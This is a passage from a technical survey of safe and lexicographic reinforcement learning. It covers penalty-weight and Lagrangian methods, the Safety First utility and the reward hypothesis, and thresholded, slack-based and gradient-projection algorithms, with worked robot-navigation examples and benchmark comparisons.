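Another option is to set the limit to zero and choose the weights by hand. *Constrained Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Solozabal, Ceberio and Takáč, 2020) does this for factory scheduling, where no machine may stand idle between jobs for longer than a set threshold. The agent minimises the total production time plus λ times the excess idle time. With a threshold of 5 minutes, a gap of 8 minutes adds 3λ, so the agent can distinguish a nearly feasible solution from a bad one, as in Lee and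 Kim's repair method.

### A penalty that cannot select the right policy

Even a perfectly chosen penalty can fail when the limit is above zero. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent in a safe state can either stay there for no reward or move to a failure state and earn 1 point. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01.

Let θ be the probability that the agent chooses the unsafe action. The point and the failure both come one step later, so the average return and the risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1, which gives a return of 0.01.

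Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent pays one step after the failure. Discounting over two steps multiplies it by 0.01, and the average return becomes

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

| Penalty | Best choice of θ | Result under the risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | Ten times the permitted risk |
| Exactly 10 | Any value from 0 to 1 | Could be unsafe, overcautious or correct |
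| Above 10 | 0 | Safe, but earns nothing |

A penalty of 10 is the only one for which the correct policy is optimal, but every other policy is then optimal too. An agent that always fails scores the same as one that never does. (These figures treat the choice as made once. If the agent chooses again on every step it stays safe, the correct probability is 1/11, and a penalty of 10 still makes all policies equal.)

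This is consistent with strong duality, which holds for constrained Markov decision processes. For any multiplier λ, the Lagrangian's maximum is at least the best return within the limit, and strong duality means that the right multiplier makes the two equal. In this example, that multiplier is 1, which corresponds to a penalty of 10 because the penalty arrives one step after the failure. The Lagrangian is then 0.1θ − (0.1θ − 0.01) = 0.01 for every θ, which is the best return within the limit.

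The theorem therefore gives the correct return and penalty, but guarantees only that the correct policy is among those that tie. Massiani and colleagues note that Lagrangian algorithms for reinforcement learning typically assume that the solution they find meets the constraint. When policies tie, it may not. In this example, an agent that fully optimised its policy after each update would keep switching between always failing and never failing whenever the multiplier crossed 1.

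With a risk limit of zero, the correct policy is θ = 0, and every penalty above 10 selects it. The difficulty is that a positive limit on average risk can require the agent to choose at random, while maximising an ordinary reward never requires randomness.

### Adding the safety budget to the state

State-augmented methods give the agent more information instead of searching for a better weight. *Saute RL* adds the unused part of the safety budget to the state. The agent receives its normal reward until it exceeds the budget, after which it receives a penalty instead. A robot that may make 25 unsafe contacts can therefore take a shortcut through a hazard when it has 20 left and go around when it has none.

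The budget now applies to each episode instead of the average. In the two-state example, a single failure uses 0.1 of risk, ten times the budget of 0.01, so the agent must never fail. Any large enough penalty selects that policy. The agent loses the return of 0.01 that random choice would have earned, but a reward can express the per-episode rule.

On a Safety Gym task where the Car robot had to reach goals, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. The agent in *Saute RL* had an average cost of 0.22, with no cost in at least 99% of episodes, and its task result was nearly the same (2.81 compared with 2.91). Its average implies that costs in the remaining episodes, at most one in a hundred, averaged at least 22. In *SteinGate*'s tests, Saute RL exceeded the limit by less than the Lagrangian agents did, but still exceeded it frequently. A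 learned policy can misjudge how much of the budget a manoeuvre will use, and it is penalised only after exceeding the budget.

A designer could also include the multiplier in the state and keep updating it after training. In the two-state example, the agent would act unsafely when the multiplier was below 1 and safely when it was above 1. Over many episodes, it could meet the limit on average by deliberately failing in one out of ten, without needing to choose at random.

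## When no single number can express the priority

A penalty weight, however large, sets a rate at which the agent may trade safety for reward. Shakerinava and colleagues study a designer who rejects any such trade because one outcome, such as the parcel robot's fall, is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible gain among safe outcomes. They call this requirement Safety First and show that no ordinary reward can express it. Their argument comes from expected utility theory, which gives the conditions under which a person's preferences between gambles amount to comparing averages of a single number.

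### Four axioms, and the one that fails

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their theory, published in the 1940s, on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, a person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
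- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Independence with food. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. In reinforcement learning, the return serves as the utility.

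An example with three outcomes shows where Safety First fails. Suppose a prompt delivery has a utility of 1, a late delivery 0 and a fall −F. A gamble that ends in a fall with probability q, and otherwise in a prompt delivery, has an expected utility of (1 − q) − qF. This equals the utility of a certain late delivery when q = 1 / (1 + F). If F is 99, this break-even risk is 1%, and if F is 999,999, it is one in a million. Raising F lowers the break-even risk, but no finite F makes it zero.

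Under Safety First, the late delivery is better at any q above zero, and the prompt delivery is better at q = 0. There is no break-even risk at which the two are equally good, which violates Continuity. Giving the fall a utility of minus infinity wouldn't help, because all gambles with any chance of a fall would then have the same average utility, as with unavoidable dead ends.

### A utility with two parts

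In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but not necessarily Continuity, each outcome can be given a list of numbers instead of one. A gamble's list is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists, entry by entry, and the person compares these lists lexicographically. So if preferences satisfy these three axioms but no single utility can represent them, they must be lexicographic.

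Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if the preferences satisfy Safety First and Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. A fall has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. A gamble that is safe with probability α, and has an average utility of v when it is safe, then has the utility

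(α − 1, αv).

The first entry ranks gambles by their probability of safety. The paper describes the second as the expected utility given safety. Strictly, it is that number multiplied by α, but the ranking is the same because the second entry matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal. For the same reason, a designer can subtract a penalty for falls from the second entry without changing any preference.

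For a finite list of options, a formula other than an average can combine the two entries into one number that preserves their priority, as Deb's scores do for a population of candidates. No formula can do this for every combination of α and v. Each probability of safety would need its own interval of the number line to hold all its values of v, and these intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. There are too many probabilities between 0 and 1 for this, because they can't be numbered first, second, third and so on, as fractions can.

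### Planning with two numbers

To extend the utility to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. Under this axiom, an event either leaves the ranking of all possible futures unchanged or makes them all equally good, as when the episode ends.

Suppose the robot earns r on a safe step, and the rest of the episode has the utility (s, v). The utility of the step and the rest together is

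(s, (1 + s)r + γv).

The safety entry carries over without discounting, so a fall counts the same whenever it happens. The factor 1 + s is the probability that the rest of the episode is safe. It appears because a fall gives the whole episode a utility of (−1, 0), erasing any points the robot earned earlier. Those points can no longer outweigh the penalty for falling, as they did in the first section, where the penalty was discounted.

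In this example, γ is 1. At a junction, the robot can choose between two doors, each with a 10% risk of a fall. The left door earns 4 points if the robot gets through safely, and the right door earns 6. From the mail room, the robot can either go to the junction, earning 3 points on the way, or take a quiet corridor that earns 2 points in total and has no risk of a fall.

| Choice | Calculation | Utility |
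|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.9 × 4 | (−0.1, 3.6) |
| Right door | 0.9 × 6 | (−0.1, 5.4) |
| Mail room to junction, then right door | 0.9 × 3 + 5.4 | (−0.1, 8.1) |
| Mail room to quiet corridor | 2 | (0, 2) |

At the junction the risks are equal, so the robot takes the right door because its reward is higher. In the mail room it takes the corridor, giving up most of the reward for safety. With an ordinary reward, the robot would keep the 3 points it earned on the way to the junction even if it then fell, so the penalty for a fall would have to be above 64 to produce the same choices. If the risk at the doors were only 0.1%, the penalty would have to be above 6,994, while the two-part utility would need no adjustment.

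### Policies that are optimal from every start

In an ordinary finite problem with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal for every starting state. Constrained problems can lack this property, called uniform optimality, because the best behaviour in a state can depend on where the agent started. Suppose the risk per trip may be at most 5%, and the junction now has a safe door and a faster one with a 10% risk. A robot that starts at the junction may take the faster door on at most half its trips. A robot that starts in the mail room reaches the junction on only half its trips, because a lift safely takes it elsewhere on the others, so it may take the faster door every time it reaches the junction.

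The best policy under a constraint can depend on how often episodes start in each state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states in which only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 safety point. In the right state, it always earns 1 of each. Safety points must average at least zero across episodes. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If three quarters of episodes start there, it must stay in two thirds of them. If half start there, it can always move, because the episodes that start on the right earn enough safety points to compensate.

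The axioms explain the difference. With a risk limit of 5%, the side corridor from the first section (20 minutes, 1% risk) is better than the fast route past the stairs (10 minutes, 10% risk), which breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss now sends the robot around the courtyard (40 minutes, no risk) half the time. The mixture with the fast route averages 25 minutes and 5% risk, and the mixture with the side corridor averages 30 minutes and 0.5% risk. Both are within the limit, so the one with the fast route is now better because it takes less time. Mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed the preference, which violates Independence.

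The limit violates Continuity too. A mixture of the side corridor and the fast route is better than the courtyard when the fast route's share is at most 4/9 and worse when it is higher, so no mixture is exactly as good as the courtyard. Bowling and colleagues point out both violations in constrained problems. Lexicographic preferences violate only Continuity. They satisfy Independence, so which door is better at the junction doesn't depend on how likely the robot was to get there.

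Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic problem has a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy if each entry's discount multiplier is below 1. The safety entry in their Safety First utility has a multiplier of 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. If episodes have a time limit and the state includes the time left, working backwards from the end also gives such a policy. Discounting safety to satisfy the theorem would change the preference. With a multiplier of 0.99, for example, a 10.1% risk of a fall one step later would be preferred to a 10% risk now.

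Deterministic policies have a practical advantage, because a company may struggle to justify a decision its software made at random. However, Szepesvári describes Eugene Feinberg's proof that, in a constrained problem, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The best deterministic policy may also earn far less reward than one that randomises.

### The reward hypothesis

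Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

The four axioms provide a utility for every complete history, and the reward for a step can be the amount the step adds to this utility. Calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on the event. They prove that a reward based on the latest step alone can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. Safety First violates the fourth axiom, and constrained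 problems violate the third and fourth.

One could reply that goals that violate the axioms are irrational and need no reward. This reply is more convincing for Independence than for Continuity. The reversal between the two routes looks like a mistake, although someone with a fixed risk budget might defend it. A person who thinks no amount of other benefit could make up for a death may be unusual, but does not seem confused.

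Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, because combining the rewards isn't enough even with the optimal multipliers. Methods for a single reward remain useful if the program keeps readjusting the multiplier. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the correct probability when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. The policy kept swinging between the two extremes when it changed faster than the multiplier, as it does in nearly all the published algorithms of this type that Szepesvári had seen.

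In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly show that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems. They treat such a problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

### One environment or every environment

These impossibility results are compatible with the theorems from planning and safe control, in which a large enough finite penalty always puts safety first. Those theorems apply to one environment at a time, and the penalty needed depends on that environment's smallest difference in risk or longest delay before failure. Bowling and colleagues define a goal before specifying any environment, so the reward has to express the preference in all of them. Each environment in those theorems has a sufficient penalty, but no single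 penalty is large enough for all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler, scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Even in one environment, a finite penalty may make the right policy optimal but rank the others incorrectly. With the robot's four routes, any weight above 2,000 makes the courtyard optimal. Suppose, though, that the choice is between two policies that are not optimal. One always takes the side corridor, with a risk of 1% and an average time of 20 minutes. The other takes the fast route on 9.99% of trips and the courtyard otherwise, with a risk of 0.999% and an average time of 37 minutes. Safety First ranks the second policy higher, but a weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight is above 1.7 million. As the fast route's share rises toward 10%, the required weight grows without limit. This matters when an agent never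 finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward even when the environment is fixed. For instance, a robot that visits two rooms might have to turn left in either one and right in the other. A reward that makes both arrangements optimal must make both turns optimal in each room, so turning left in both rooms also becomes optimal. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

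### Ranked goals in temporal logic

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) translates a strict ranking into a single reward, so it is a good test of this distinction. Its goals, such as "never enter a dangerous square" or "visit square 1 again and again forever", are written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. The agent should maximise the probability of achieving the first goal, then the probability of achieving the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on.

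The translation gives each goal a weight. The lowest goal has a weight of 1, and every other goal's weight is at least

1 + 1/p_min

times the weight of the goal below it. Here p_min is the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities with which any two deterministic policies achieve the same goal. If p_min is 0.25, the weights for three goals can be 25, 5 and 1. A better policy then gains at least 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 on the top goal, while it can lose at most 5 + 1 = 6 on the others. If p_min is 0.001, the top weight has to be about a million. If every result is certain, p_min is 1 and the ratio is 2, close to the base that Veer and colleagues needed for ranked traffic rules.

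The weights depend on the environment because p_min does. The theorem in the extended version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), shows that suitable weights exist for a given environment, which is consistent with the impossibility result. A learning agent usually doesn't know p_min, and Hahn and colleagues set the ratio by hand, to 10 in most tests and 20 in some harder ones. A ratio of 20 is certain to be enough only if p_min is at least about 5%.

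In one test, a robot on a grid of 28 squares moved one or two squares at a time, each with probability 0.5 when there was room. The table shows the probability of achieving each goal under the policies it learned with two rankings.

| Top priority | Keep revisiting a pair of marked squares | Avoid danger | Reach a charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisiting | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding danger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

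Both results match the optimal values that Hahn and colleagues had worked out, and every experiment took less than four minutes. The method therefore works with moderate weights in small environments, but these tests don't include the tiny differences in probability that would require enormous weights.

The translation also introduces a small error that strict ranking cannot tolerate. A goal such as visiting a square forever never finishes, so each time the agent makes progress, the program ends the episode with a small probability and gives the reward then. Occasionally this rewards an agent that made some progress but would later have failed. Hahn and colleagues note that in a strict comparison, even a tiny error on the top goal would outweigh every real difference on the goals below. A weighted sum still selects the right policy if the error is small enough. More recently, *Average Reward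 Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) extended this approach to an agent that maximises a separate reward among the policies that best satisfy a logical goal.

### Is a single reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a broader claim than Sutton's in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and language, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They acknowledge that tasks can have several objectives, but argue that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as different attitudes to risk. In their view, methods for special cases such as multiple objectives seldom generalise, while a solution to the general problem also solves them.

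Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the general case is a list of rewards, and that a single reward is the special case where the list has one entry. They give lexicographic order as an example of a preference that no scalar can represent. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when priorities change. If the robot's owner decided that quietness mattered more than speed at night, an agent trained on one combined reward would have no separate record of how noisy each route was. Their examples from biology include pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. They agree that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, including imitation.

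Safety First does not refute Silver and colleagues, because their hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent develops while maximising a reward in its environment and doesn't require every preference to have a reward. In one finite environment, a large enough penalty might produce the same best behaviour as a strict ranking. But their argument is weaker as advice to a designer, who can't calculate that penalty for an agent that will act in places nobody has examined. A separate safety entry is most useful in those cases.

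It is less clear how often anyone needs such an entry. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that it could help keep an AI system inside a restricted test environment, but they concede that goals that rule out every trade-off may be uncommon. A company that sends out a delivery robot has probably accepted some risk of an accident in return for the deliveries, and is unlikely to want the long detours that strict priority can require for a tiny gain in safety.

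## Learning from separate rewards in order of priority

Like a planner that compares policies using a two-part utility, a learning agent can keep safety and task reward separate. It estimates a return for each reward and compares the estimates in order of priority, so the designer doesn't have to set a penalty weight. But estimated returns are almost never exactly equal, so the agent needs a rule for when two actions count as equally safe, and most problems with these methods come from that rule.

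### Filtering actions one reward at a time

Like the deep Q-network in the routing problem, ordinary Q-learning estimates the return that will follow each action. The estimate, called the Q-value, assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the Q-value of the action it took towards

reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state).

This update relies on the Bellman equation, in which the best return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted best return from the following state.

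In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a version of Q-learning for several ranked rewards, now known as thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. As Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe it in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns one Q-value per reward. Every reward except the last has a threshold, and the agent treats any value above the threshold as equal to it. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value for the first reward, chooses among these by the second, and so on.

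Take three of the parcel robot's four routes again, with safety first and speed second.

| Route | Probability of no fall | Capped at 0.95 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stairs, fast | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Side corridor | 0.99 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Around the courtyard | 1.00 | 0.95 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the robot discards the route past the stairs and takes the side corridor, the faster of the two remaining routes. With a threshold of 1, only the courtyard remains, as under strict priority. If ice made every route riskier and the best probability was 0.93, no route would reach the threshold of 0.95, and the robot would take the safest one, however slow.

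A 2019 variant by Li and Czarnecki uses slack instead of a threshold, keeping every action whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. A slack of 0.05 also selects the side corridor here. On the icy day, it would still let the robot choose by speed among routes whose probability is at least 0.88.

### Agents that never reach the goal

The Bellman equation assumes that the agent will always take the best action for the reward being learned. A thresholded agent often chooses a faster action that is safe enough over the safest one. Its safety values then describe a policy it doesn't follow, and Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee no longer applies.

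Rewards that arrive before the end of an episode cause another problem, as Peter Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated in 2011. Suppose the robot may spend at most 10 minutes per trip near the stairs and has already spent 8. If it compares only future time with the limit, it will accept an action that leads to 9 more minutes, although the total will be 17. The right choice depends on the time already spent, which the state doesn't include. Tercan and Prabhu show that adding this amount to the state solves the problem for one constraint, much as adding the unused safety budget does in *Saute RL*. With several ranked constraints, the agent would also have to find out how many of them it can satisfy together.

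Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in tasks as simple as a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty square in between. The agent's first priority is to reach the goal, and its second is to avoid the penalty square. It can do both by taking a four-move detour instead of the direct two-move route.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. A threshold of 100 makes the agent ignore the penalty, because only the final move into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent must take the action with the highest value for its first priority, which leads straight over the penalty square. Without discounting, every action has a value of 100, because the agent can still reach the goal afterward. All actions then meet the threshold, and the agent can satisfy its second priority by avoiding the penalty square without ever going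 to the goal.

Slack doesn't help either. At the start, the direct route has a value of 90 and the detour 72.9, so the slack must be at least 17.1 to allow the detour. On the last square of the detour, moving into the goal has a value of 100 and bumping into the wall 90, so the slack must be below 10 to rule out bumping into the wall on every step. A slack value can meet both conditions only if the discount factor is below about 0.618, the same value as in Jena and colleagues' looping example.

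The failure occurs when the first reward is for reaching an end state and the second gives the agent no reason to finish. A second reward for speed would make the agent take the final step.

In a longer maze, the agent should go around squares with a high penalty and accept those with a lower one. A single slack may not allow this, because the same two-step detour reduces the discounted return by 17.1 just before the goal but by only 13.9 two squares earlier, where the goal's value is discounted more. A slack large enough to allow the late detour therefore also allows the early one.

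Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by updating the first values with the actions the agent would actually take. This made the values unstable. Once waiting beside the goal counts as acceptable, the agent may wait, which lowers the value of waiting until it is no longer acceptable. The agent then enters the goal, the value of waiting rises again, and the cycle repeats.

### When ranked Q-learning converges

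Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these failures by requiring a very small slack. Their agent filters actions by each reward in turn and picks at random from those that remain. When it updates the second value, it looks only at next actions that pass the first filter, so the second value reflects what the agent will be allowed to do. They prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under these conditions:

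- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.
- The slack is above zero but smaller than the difference between any two actions' true values in the same state, for every reward.

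Taken literally, the last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the first reward would decide every choice. The proof also works if the slack is below the smallest nonzero difference. The filter then keeps truly equal actions together despite small errors in their estimates, and separates actions that differ.

As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, a designer generally can't know this difference in advance. The same obstacle prevented designers from calculating a sufficient penalty. For a slack of any size, they prove a weaker result. In the long run, the agent's loss on the first reward is at most

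slack / (1 − γ),

and the same limit applies to the second. There is no guarantee for a third reward or any below it.

### How a small slack adds up

The division by 1 − γ can turn a negligible slack into a total loss. Suppose the robot patrols a passage beside the stairs. Its first reward is 0.1 points for every step it stays away from the edge, and its second is for speed, which is higher along the edge. With a discount factor of 0.99, always staying away is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 points.

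Walking along the edge for one step and then keeping away is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. That is 0.1, or 1%, less than keeping away from the start, so a slack of 0.1 permits the step. On the next step, the agent compares 10 with 9.9 again and makes the same choice, so it walks along the edge forever and earns 0 on its first priority instead of 10. Skalse and colleagues use an equally simple example, with one state and two actions, to prove that their limit can't be tightened.

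A designer who wanted to lose no more than 0.5 in total could use the formula to set the slack at 0.005. But each step along the edge loses 0.1, so the robot would never take one, even though five steps would stay within the permitted loss. In this example, slack allows either all of these steps or none. Tercan and Prabhu similarly note that in earlier planning work by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, slacks small enough to carry a guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

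Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, also apply slack state by state. They add minus infinity to the lowest-priority Q-value of any action that a higher priority forbids, and 0 to the others. This gives each action a single number, but it works like a learned action mask. Unlike an infinite penalty for a fall, the mask can leave an action with a small risk available if the slack allows it. They also give the agent a bonus for randomness while it learns the higher priorities, so that it discovers more near-optimal actions to choose from when it learns the lower ones.

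### The safety experiments

Filtering requires the agent to compare actions one by one, which is impractical if an action is a steering angle or a motor force. Skalse and colleagues therefore developed policy-gradient versions, which adjust the policy directly. The agent first reduces its safety cost as far as it can. It then increases its reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the cost near that level. The two steps can run at once because they use different learning speeds.

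The designer doesn't need to set a cost limit, because the agent's own best result serves as the limit. This is useful when nobody knows how safe an agent can be in a new environment. But if training stalls at a 10% risk of a fall, the limit becomes 10%. So one of the two versions is guaranteed only to find a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve.

Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three constrained methods, running each ten times in three environments. The constrained methods had to keep the cost within a limit, while the lexicographic agents had to minimize it.

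- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** Leaving a safe region added to the cost, and the constrained methods had a limit of 10. The value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward of the safer agents, roughly as much as agents trained without constraints. The policy-gradient versions reduced cost further and earned less.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, and the main cost limit was 5. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-gradient agents earned the most, with costs similar to those of two of the constrained methods.
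- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Arriving earned 10 points and each collision cost 1. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, although all of them learned to arrive more often.

Skalse and colleagues say the agents at the intersection failed gracefully, because they still improved on their second objective. That description is reasonable if the first objective is a preference. But if it is a safety rule, the agents learned to cross without learning to avoid collisions, and a designer would probably prefer a car that stayed where it was.

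### Altering the update to protect the first return

Tercan and Prabhu's own solution also changes the policy directly, but it uses geometry instead of a multiplier. The gradient of a return is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases that return fastest. If g₁ is the gradient for safety and g₂ the gradient for speed, multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives g₁ · g₂. A negative result means that an update for speed would reduce safety. The agent can remove the harmful part of the update by using

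d = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁.

For example, let g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2). Then g₁ · g₂ = −2 and |g₁|² = 4, so d = (0, 2). The new direction keeps the part of the speed update that doesn't oppose safety.

This protects the first return only for infinitely small steps. Suppose safety is 10 − x² − y² and the current parameters are (−1, 0), where safety is 9 and its gradient is the g₁ above. A step of length 0.2 in the direction of d lowers safety to 8.96, because the surface curves downwards. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction slightly towards g₁. With a tilt of 10 degrees, a step of the same length raises safety to 9.03.

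At each update, the algorithm finds the most important return that is still below its threshold and takes the gradient of that return. It then adjusts the direction to protect every higher-priority return, and stops if no suitable direction exists. The algorithm provably raises the current return without lowering the higher-priority ones if the steps are small and each return is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, but a neural network's return generally isn't concave.

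In the type of maze where thresholded Q-learning failed, four of ten training runs with this method produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In another maze, where the first priority was to avoid penalties along the way, seven of ten did. On a task with six ranked objectives, the method worked only with a suitable tilt, and projection without tilt failed.

### LPPG-RL and the navigation results

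*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses projection without a tilt by default. With several priorities, correcting a direction for the second can bring back a conflict with the first, so the method repeats the corrections until it finds the permitted direction closest to the lowest-priority gradient. With one goal, this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver, but the advantage disappeared at around 100 goals.

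They also noticed that the agent could spend its early training near low-priority goals and learn little about the higher priorities. Each update therefore picks a priority level at random and improves that objective while protecting those above it, so the agent trains on avoiding obstacles as often as on reaching a goal.

Qiu and colleagues prove that each update improves the returns if the step size is at most 2(gᵢ · d) / (Lᵢ|d|²) for every protected objective i, where Lᵢ measures how sharply that return curves. But if the projection has just removed a conflict with objective i, gᵢ · d is zero, so the largest permitted step is also zero and the guarantee doesn't cover the updates that most need projection.

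In the navigation test, an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Method | Staying on the map (best: 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (best: 0) | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues, policy gradient | 100 | −20 | 740 |
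| LPPG-RL without random priority levels | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle. The others earned more at the goal because they drove through it. With two goals, LPPG-RL completed all four objectives whichever goal ranked higher. Tercan and Prabhu's method missed the second goal, and the method from Skalse and colleagues still hit the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues ran the older methods themselves and attribute those methods' failures partly to thresholds and settings that are hard to choose, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

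Strict lexicographic comparison would rank LPPG-RL last in this table, because 98 is less than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to random exploration and count the objective as completed. That is sensible, but it means they judge the results with some slack that the algorithm itself doesn't use.

A test with a simulated humanoid robot had a similar result. The priorities, in order, were to stay upright, move forward and save energy. LPPG-RL scored 108 for forward movement, compared with 62 for ordinary PPO with the default weights, and used less energy. But it scored 543 for staying upright, compared with 571 for PPO. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to picking priority levels at random, which leaves only part of the training for staying upright. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but a method that prioritizes staying upright should do at least as well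 as PPO there.

### Learning from recorded data only

Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms guarantee a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. LexiSafe, which Yang and colleagues tested on driving data, avoids violations during training because it learns only from stored records.

LexiSafe estimates how far each recorded action's cost is above or below what is typical in that state. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with lower costs relative to what is typical. With the settings used in the experiments, an action whose cost is 1 below typical gets a weight of about 2.7, and one whose cost is 1 above gets 0.37. Because the policy learns by imitation, it tends to avoid actions that don't appear in the data.

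In the reward phase, the weight becomes e^(βa − λc), where a is the action's advantage in reward, c is its extra cost, and β and λ are coefficients. If β and λ are both 1, an action with a reward 3 higher than usual and a cost 2 higher than usual gets a weight of about 2.7. LexiSafe can therefore favour an action that is more dangerous than usual, unless λ has risen enough to prevent it.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the cost after the safety phase can exceed the permitted level. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so halving it takes four times as much data. It grows with the size of the network and with the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the new policy would meet. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy rises with the fourth power of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 1.6 billion at the discount factor they used, γ =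 0.995. The limit shows which factors matter, but a designer can't use it to work out how much data is enough. Yang and colleagues note that it may be loose and that the mismatch is hard to estimate.

LexiSafe was compared with five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. A normalised cost below 1 meant a policy stayed within the limit. Three methods stayed within it on every task, and the table shows their averages.

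| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The other three methods exceeded the cost limit on three, five and eight tasks. LexiSafe earned the most reward, but its average cost was about nine times FISOR's. If lower cost always took priority over reward, FISOR would rank first. Yang and colleagues treat all costs below the limit as equally safe, so the benchmark tests how much reward an agent can earn within that limit, and LexiSafe does well on this test.

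The driving test came closer to testing the ranking. LexiSafe reduced crashes and speeding in whichever order the designers specified. The researchers compared it with an agent that subtracted both costs from its reward, weighting speeding at 1 and crashes at 10 to 5,000. None of these weights made that agent comparably safe. However, LexiSafe also had a separate safety phase and could adjust its weights during training, so the result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

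### When the second reward has no effect

Without slack, small errors in the value estimates for the first reward can decide the choice. If two routes are perfectly safe but the agent estimates their values as 0.981 and 0.983, it takes the second route even if it is twice as long. Gradually reducing the slack to zero can lead to the same mistake. Skalse and colleagues warn that if the slack shrinks faster than the estimation errors, the agent may keep treating equal actions as different, so they suggest reducing it very slowly.

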